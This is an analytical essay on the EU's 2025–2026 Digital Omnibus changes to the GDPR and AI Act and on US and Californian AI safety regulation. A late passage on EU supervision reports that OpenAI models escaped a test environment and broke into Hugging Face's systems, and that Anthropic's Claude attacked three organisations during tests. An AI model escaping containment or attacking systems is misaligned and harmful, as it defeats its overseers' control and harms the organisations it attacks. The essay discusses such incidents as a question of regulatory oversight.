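Germany and France opposed the plan and warned that it could harm European business, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Cyprus deleted the plan after ambassadors discussed it on 8 June. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026) attributes the deletion to technical difficulties and too little evidence about the effects on the economy and human rights.

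The October mandate leaves cookies under the 2002 directive and lengthens the list of purposes that don't need consent, such as measuring a site's audience or keeping a user's device secure. Some consent banners would therefore disappear. Rudl also reports that sites would have to wait four months before asking for consent again. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions.

This was a clear success for the competitiveness argument. Governments had made this argument before the decision, and the official reasons included the economic effects. The effect was to block an improvement, as lobbyists had often done during the GDPR negotiations. The longer list of exceptions, however, reduces existing protection, though only slightly if sites use the exceptions just to count visitors.

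### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

The definition of personal data divided governments from the beginning. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS supported the aim of simplification but opposed the new definition in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026. Ten days later, Cyprus circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which dropped the new definition and asked the EDPB for guidelines instead. Most governments still supported that choice in April.

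Governments disagreed sharply in their written comments in March. Latvia objected that clauses written for AI would undermine a law meant to apply to every technology (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). Germany wanted to go further than the Commission by exempting small firms and low-risk uses of data from the GDPR where the EU treaties allowed it.

Cyprus dropped the AI clause in its second compromise, in mid-April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) gives three reasons. The clause added nothing, because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. It would also single out one technology and one legal ground. Finally, an unconditional right to object might be hard to put into practice, given how AI models work. The first two reasons protect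 the GDPR's structure, but the third spares AI companies the duty to honour that right.

Governments were now stricter than the regulators on this point. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the EDPS had accepted the clause on condition that it included safeguards. Cyprus kept the exception for sensitive data but limited it to "incidental and residual" cases. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that in May Cyprus also excluded what people type into a chatbot.

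Supporters of the original package thought little of it was left. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) counted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms as deleted by 21 May. Noerr reported that the Commission feared the Council's changes would defeat the purpose of the package. In June Cyprus made some concessions. It lengthened the deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours because several governments wanted a more ambitious text, and it mentioned AI as a possible legitimate interest in the preamble, which explains the law but does not create rules.

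The Council of the European Union prepared a negotiating mandate for ambassadors to consider on 26 June, but governments had not agreed on it when Ireland took over the chair in July. By September Ireland had proposed putting the AI clause back, according to a leaked paper that the campaign group noyb published in *KI* (2026). Governments approved the clause on 21 October as Article 88bis.

noyb points out that most of the big American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. That gives Ireland a motive, but it could not pass the clause alone, because the Council needed a qualified majority. Other governments had been asking for a bolder text before Ireland took the chair, and so had business groups. The best explanation is that a majority wanted something to show for a year of simplification, and that the Irish chair was readier than the Cypriot one to find it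 in AI. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, though not necessarily to protect privacy. Germany's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and the length of the pause between cookie requests. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause, and Germany could have supported that clause while rejecting the package as a whole.

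### How much the AI clause would change

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called the clause "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including chats and posts from decades ago, and that it requires no safeguards beyond those that already apply. Rudl, more cautiously, writes that the legal ground would still be the GDPR's existing article on legitimate interest, with a right to object, though he considers that ground shaky.

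If Rudl is right, companies would gain little from the clause, since Meta already trains on Europeans' public posts under legitimate interest. Cyprus made the same point when it called the clause unnecessary.

However, Cyprus also gave a reason to take noyb's warning seriously when it wrote in June that naming AI in the law could prejudge how regulators weigh a company's interest against a person's rights. Today a regulator can find that a particular use of old posts fails that test, and the company has to persuade a court otherwise. If Article 88bis were in force, the company could argue that legislators had already decided in favour of AI. noyb probably overstates the effect by treating that argument as already won. Still, the clause would favour AI companies more than current law does, and courts would take years to determine by how much.

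The change would therefore weaken data protection modestly in law but could weaken it much more in practice. The Council could reduce that risk by restoring the unconditional right to object from the Commission's version. Cyprus doubted whether developers could honour such a right after training a model, but they could honour objections received before training, as Meta did.

### Too timid, too far, or the wrong remedy

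Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 industry found the package's changes too slow, while digital rights groups thought they went too far.

Businesses want less duplication as well as fewer restrictions. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology trade association that had opposed parts of the GDPR in 2012, welcomed the proposal in *Digital omnibus* (2026) but called it "largely an administrative clean-up". In its view, the rules that decide whether European manufacturers can build businesses on data and AI were mostly still in place. Its long-standing complaints about overlapping laws and multiple portals for reporting the same incident are well founded, and addressing them need not reduce anyone's protection. The Council nevertheless rejected the single EU portal in favour of national ones, so a company with customers in ten countries may still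 have to use several.

Schrems thinks the AI clause will harm European companies. Most of them have neither the data nor the money to compete with American ones, so a general permission to use old data most helps the companies that have collected the most. Economic research gives this some support, since small technology companies lost far more from the GDPR than large ones. A start-up could also benefit by copying public posts, as Meta does, but it has no access to the private archives that a large platform has built up over twenty years.

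Others argue that firmer enforcement would make Europe more competitive. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Robin Berjon, a technologist who advises on digital policy, accepts that European rules have become too complicated but argues that companies invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. Berjon finds that only a few of the Commission's provisions would achieve this. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, wants the EU to keep its current definition of personal data and impose fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue for AI systems that conflict with its core values.

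Predictability is a good argument, because unclear rules cost companies money and a firm that complies gains when its rivals can't get away with ignoring the law. The economic case for larger fines is weaker, because no study has shown that stricter enforcement raises investment or growth. Supporters of enforcement and of deregulation both rely on effects that nobody has measured well. Rewriting the GDPR also creates uncertainty, because lawyers spent years learning what "legitimate interest" meant and a new article would make them start again on AI.

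### A divided Parliament

The European Parliament could still change the result. Several of its political groups objected before the Commission had published its proposal. In a letter of 12 November 2025, five members of the liberal Renew group asked the Commission to withdraw the parts that conflicted with fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, welcomed the package. Eva Maydell, an EPP member, said in the group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* that "every euro spent ticking a box is a euro not spent on innovation".

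The civil liberties and industry committees share responsibility for the proposal. The industry committee chose Aura Salla, who had previously lobbied for Meta, as its negotiator. Transparency International EU and other watchdogs sent a letter asking the committee to withdraw the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). Their concern was reasonable, but the shared responsibility limited her influence. The civil liberties committee's draft in June would have strengthened privacy and removed some of the relief for companies. The joint draft that followed on 25 June largely kept that draft's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

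The two committees reached that draft partly by leaving out issues on which the groups disagreed, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* explains. Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and cookies, and noyb scored them all in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Greens scored best. Even the Socialists, by noyb's count, proposed 25 amendments that would weaken privacy, against 37 that would strengthen it. As with LobbyPlag's totals in 2013, it is unclear from these counts which amendments have a chance of passing.

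On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal, a coalition that included the French human rights league (LDH) urged legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). At the time, Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027.

That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of disagreements within the EPP. The federation and its Nordic counterparts are using the pause to press for seven changes that would take the simplification further. The final negotiations among Parliament, the Council and the Commission can't begin until Parliament has a position, and meanwhile the existing rules on all six subjects remain in force.

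## AI safety rules under the same arguments, 2023–2026

The AI half of the Digital Omnibus became law in eight months, while the data protection half stalled in the European Parliament. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and postpones many of the Act's duties that had not yet taken effect. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked the main federal rules on advanced AI on his first day back in office, and later tried to stop states from enforcing their own. Supporters of these changes argued, as opponents of data protection had, that strict rules would make their countries lose investment and technological leadership. But in the second half of 2026, the EU and the US federal government began to supervise the largest AI companies more closely.

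### The dispute over binding rules for the largest models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and classed others, such as screening job applicants or controlling borders, as "high-risk". High-risk uses stayed legal, but the developer had to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and let a human oversee the system.

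A model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft job rejections doesn't fit easily into a list of uses. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large general models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. In November 2023, late in Parliament's closed negotiations with the Commission and national governments, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Their reasons were mainly economic. Europe had a few promising developers, notably Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and the three governments feared that the rules would hold them back while American rivals pulled ahead. Both companies had lobbied for lighter rules, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral.

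The three governments mostly lost, because the deal of December 2023 included binding duties for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Every developer has to document how its model works and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that no European model was publicly known to have passed at the time. The competitiveness argument did not make the rules voluntary, but it may have helped keep the strictest ones from applying to European companies.

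Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. About two weeks earlier, Mistral had announced a partnership with Microsoft. The deal annoyed legislators who had heard for months that Mistral needed protection from American dominance.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

People harmed by an AI system often can't prove what went wrong, because only the company has the records. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

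In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement, the same reason it gave for dropping the ePrivacy Regulation. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, blamed industry lobbying. That same week, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The timing raised suspicions of American pressure, but the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and some governments thought it unnecessary because the EU had just extended its law on defective products to software.

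Nobody lost existing protection when the Commission withdrew the directive. The product law, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, is only a partial substitute. It compensates people mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for a job applicant rejected because of biased software.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed its amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

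| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
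| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay had broad support. Parliament's two responsible committees backed it in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Parliament's talks with governments broke down in April over products that EU safety laws already cover (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*), but they reached a deal on 7 May. The committees approved the deal by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The full Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). More than a quarter of the members who took part abstained, about twice the share in the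 committees' vote on the deal. Governments gave their final approval on 29 June.

Parliament added the ban on nudification, which covers AI systems that create sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. According to Parliament's announcement of the deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the ban applies both to apps made for this purpose and to general image generators sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use. The outcry over Grok's sexualised images in early 2026 came as Parliament was preparing its position. The scandal made the law stricter, although the package was meant to lighten it.

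Some of the other changes simplify the rules. Machinery manufacturers no longer have to follow both the AI Act and the machinery rules. Instead, the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and the deal calls for an equivalent level of safety. Whether anyone loses protection depends on how soon the Commission writes those requirements and how strict they are. Makers of other products are also exempt from the high-risk duties if their AI only assists users or improves performance and its failure would not endanger anyone.

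### Whether missing standards explain the delay

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but does not say how accurate. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Without one, it has to interpret the law itself and hope that the regulator agrees.

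The bodies writing the standards had indeed missed their original deadline of April 2025. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, also notes delays in naming the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Governments were responsible for naming them, so the EU's lack of readiness was partly their fault.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also urged the Commission to pause the Act for two years on competitiveness grounds. The Commission publicly refused. In September Mario Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one. Ministers relied on the economic argument when they adopted it. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the governments' announcement, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calls the amendment a step towards "a more competitive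 European Union".

In their letter, the companies had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, which allows a comparison of the two explanations. Developers of those models had no formal standards either, but they did have a code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published that July. Their duties took effect on time in August 2025. The same economic argument therefore succeeded only where companies had no detailed guidance. This means the missing standards were a cause of the delay, and probably a necessary one.

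The economic argument may still have affected how the EU dealt with the problem. Legislators could have kept the start date and told regulators to be lenient with companies that made a reasonable effort. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the governments turned those deadlines into fixed start dates. Companies can plan more easily, but the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

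From August 2026, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have had to examine its training data for bias, keep records and make sure that a recruiter could overrule the software. It now has another 16 months. Applicants can still use the GDPR and discrimination law, but those help mostly after someone suspects that a decision was unfair. Some of the lost protection may be permanent, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start only if the developer later makes significant changes to their design. The Commission proposed moving that cut-off together with the start date, so a later start exempts more systems. The delay is a moderate erosion of protection and has a genuine reason behind it, but the erosion would become serious if the EU postponed the rules again.

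### California's two bills

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

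California, where most leading American developers are based, had meanwhile tried to regulate them itself. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose breach of the law led to serious harm.

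OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that it applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving away. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there.

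Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against holding back innovation, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law requires no outside audits, and fines can't exceed $1 million per violation. Newsom accepted a size threshold in 2025, so that can't have been the decisive problem in 2024. The requirements for companies had changed much more. An expert group he appointed after the veto had also recommended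 transparency rules, which made a second bill easier to sign.

The economic argument probably helped defeat the stronger bill, but Californians still ended up with more protection than before, because no earlier state law had imposed these requirements.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

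In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave three objections to state AI laws. He argued that differing state laws are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate companies beyond the state's borders. The first objection is fair for laws that cover ordinary businesses using AI, but it is much weaker against SB 53, which hardly affects start-ups.

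A president can't cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued throughout. But a state may change its law under pressure before a court rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

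The lawsuits were not the only cause. Polis had worried about the effect on innovation when he signed the original law, and the legislature had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. New York's governor, by contrast, signed a law on the most advanced models within ten days of the order, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

In Congress, the concessions needed to pass a national law kept growing. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers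 of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. These areas include much of what SB 53 covers. Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. In November Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

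A year after Trump's order, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and it's unclear whether his task force will win a ruling before Congress acts. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard, but not an end to differing state laws.

### The argument about racing China

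American opponents of strict AI rules often cite competition with China. Trump's order links American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance", and Vance said in Paris that nobody would win the AI future through "hand-wringing about safety".

The argument depends on four claims: that whichever country leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, that China is close enough to take the lead, that safety rules slow American developers enough to matter, and that China would not slow down in return. If all four are true, a country that regulates alone gives up its lead without making the world safer, because its rival builds the dangerous systems anyway. This argument is more serious than the economic case against the GDPR, since a government can't easily make up for a lost military advantage.

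The third claim is a weak objection to the rules now in force. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford to publish a safety plan and report its accidents. The claim would be stronger against a rule that made developers wait for approval before each release, because a wait of several months could eliminate much of a narrow lead.

China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. This requirement delays Chinese companies too, but the assessment is largely about political content, so it doesn't show that Beijing shares American worries about safety.

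A government can protect its lead in other ways too. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had allegedly reached China through another company. Enforcing the export restrictions might do more for the American lead than repealing a reporting duty. Some safety rules also help a country stay ahead. For example, a law that makes developers protect their models from theft makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing one.

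### Cost, timing and voluntary agreements

Opponents of the AI Act have also relied on estimates of its cost. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. It based this prediction on a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had done for the Commission. The CEPS researchers objected that the prediction misused their figures. They had expected only a small share of AI systems to count as high-risk, and their largest cost figures applied to companies that started with no quality controls. Both estimates were for an early draft of the law, and nobody can yet measure the actual cost of duties that have not taken effect.

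A better argument for lighter rules is that legislators can't predict how the technology will develop. The EU, for example, had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through negotiating the AI Act. But that is mainly a reason to keep technical details out of the statute, as the EU did when it left many of them to a code of practice.

The Trump administration prefers agreements with companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Six of the companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An agreement like this can take effect in weeks, whereas the AI Act took more than three years. But a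 company can break such an agreement without breaking the law, and the next president can abandon it.

Not all AI companies oppose legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has circulated its own draft of a federal law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A developer may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits its business. Technology companies similarly welcomed the GDPR's one-stop-shop but fought its fines.

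### Closer supervision in late 2026

Security concerns also led the American government towards more oversight. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order also directed agencies to work with companies to find and fix weaknesses in software, including software used by hospitals and power companies. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) traces an earlier draft of such an order partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

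In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By early December the force had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. No statute backed this instruction. California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits too, but the state dropped that requirement from SB 53.

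Hashim and colleagues compare three bills now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
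- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model harms outsiders in ways they did not intend. It would also let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. It's still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The three bills have not yet changed what any company must do, but they show that legislators now want more than they did in June, when Trahan was willing to freeze state laws for three years.

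Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Incidents involving two developers' models gave it its first test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies questions in October.

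Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it lost that argument, it would have little power over a model until release, although these two incidents show that a model can do damage before then.

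Britain has no general law on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, so for now the call places no new duties on companies in Britain.

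### Features that affect how long AI rules last

AI safety rules differ from data protection law in ways that could make them easier or harder to weaken.

| | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Fundamental right to data protection | Mainly the single market | Mainly the single market | Ordinary state law |
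| Who can complain | Anyone whose data is involved, with a right to sue an inactive regulator | Anyone, but with no similar right to sue | Companies that build on the model | The public can report incidents; only the attorney general can seek fines |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | Mostly national authorities | The Commission | The attorney general |
| Where the details come from | Regulators and courts | Technical standards | A code of practice | Developers' own safety plans |
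| Who has duties | Almost every organisation | Developers and users of listed systems | Model developers, with the strictest duties for a few | A few large developers |

The Court of Justice relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to strike down the Data Retention Directive, but the Charter contains no right to safe AI. The AI Act rests mainly on the single-market article of the EU treaty, which the EU has used both to raise and to lower data protection standards. Legislators who weaken the AI Act therefore run less risk of losing in court than those who weaken data protection. Anyone challenging the delay to the Act would have to show that it violated another right, such as non-discrimination. American executive orders are even easier to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

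Many of the most important data protection cases began with complaints from people whose own data was at stake, such as Max Schrems. The worst harms that AI safety rules are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, have no victim who could complain until it is too late to prevent them. Before then, the developer's employees are the people most likely to notice a problem. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers may therefore help authorities learn of problems, as complaints do under the GDPR. In the EU, independent scientists can also alert the Commission to risks from general-purpose models.

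Central enforcement avoids the disputes among national regulators that slowed the first big GDPR cases. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so a developer can't choose a lenient regulator by moving to another member state. The 2026 amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office supervision of many systems that companies build on their own models. EEAS lists exceptions, including police work, border control and banking, where national authorities remain in charge. The disadvantage is that the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it supervises are based.

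The high-risk rules depend on technical standards, so anyone who delays the standards can also delay the rules. Companies' employees help write the standards because they know the technology, and the work can fall behind without anyone intending it. The GDPR did not depend on such standards, and its duties took effect on schedule in May 2018, although many companies and some regulators were not ready.

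The strictest AI safety rules apply to very few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors defended it by saying it covers only a "handful of companies". The cost to small firms, one of the best arguments against the GDPR, is therefore a weaker argument against these rules, and a regulator with a modest staff can watch a handful of developers more closely than millions of organisations. But those few companies are rich, can easily coordinate, and know far more about their models than any regulator does. Governments also increasingly want the models for their own defence, so a developer that threatens to withhold one has more influence than Meta had when it delayed its AI assistant in Europe.
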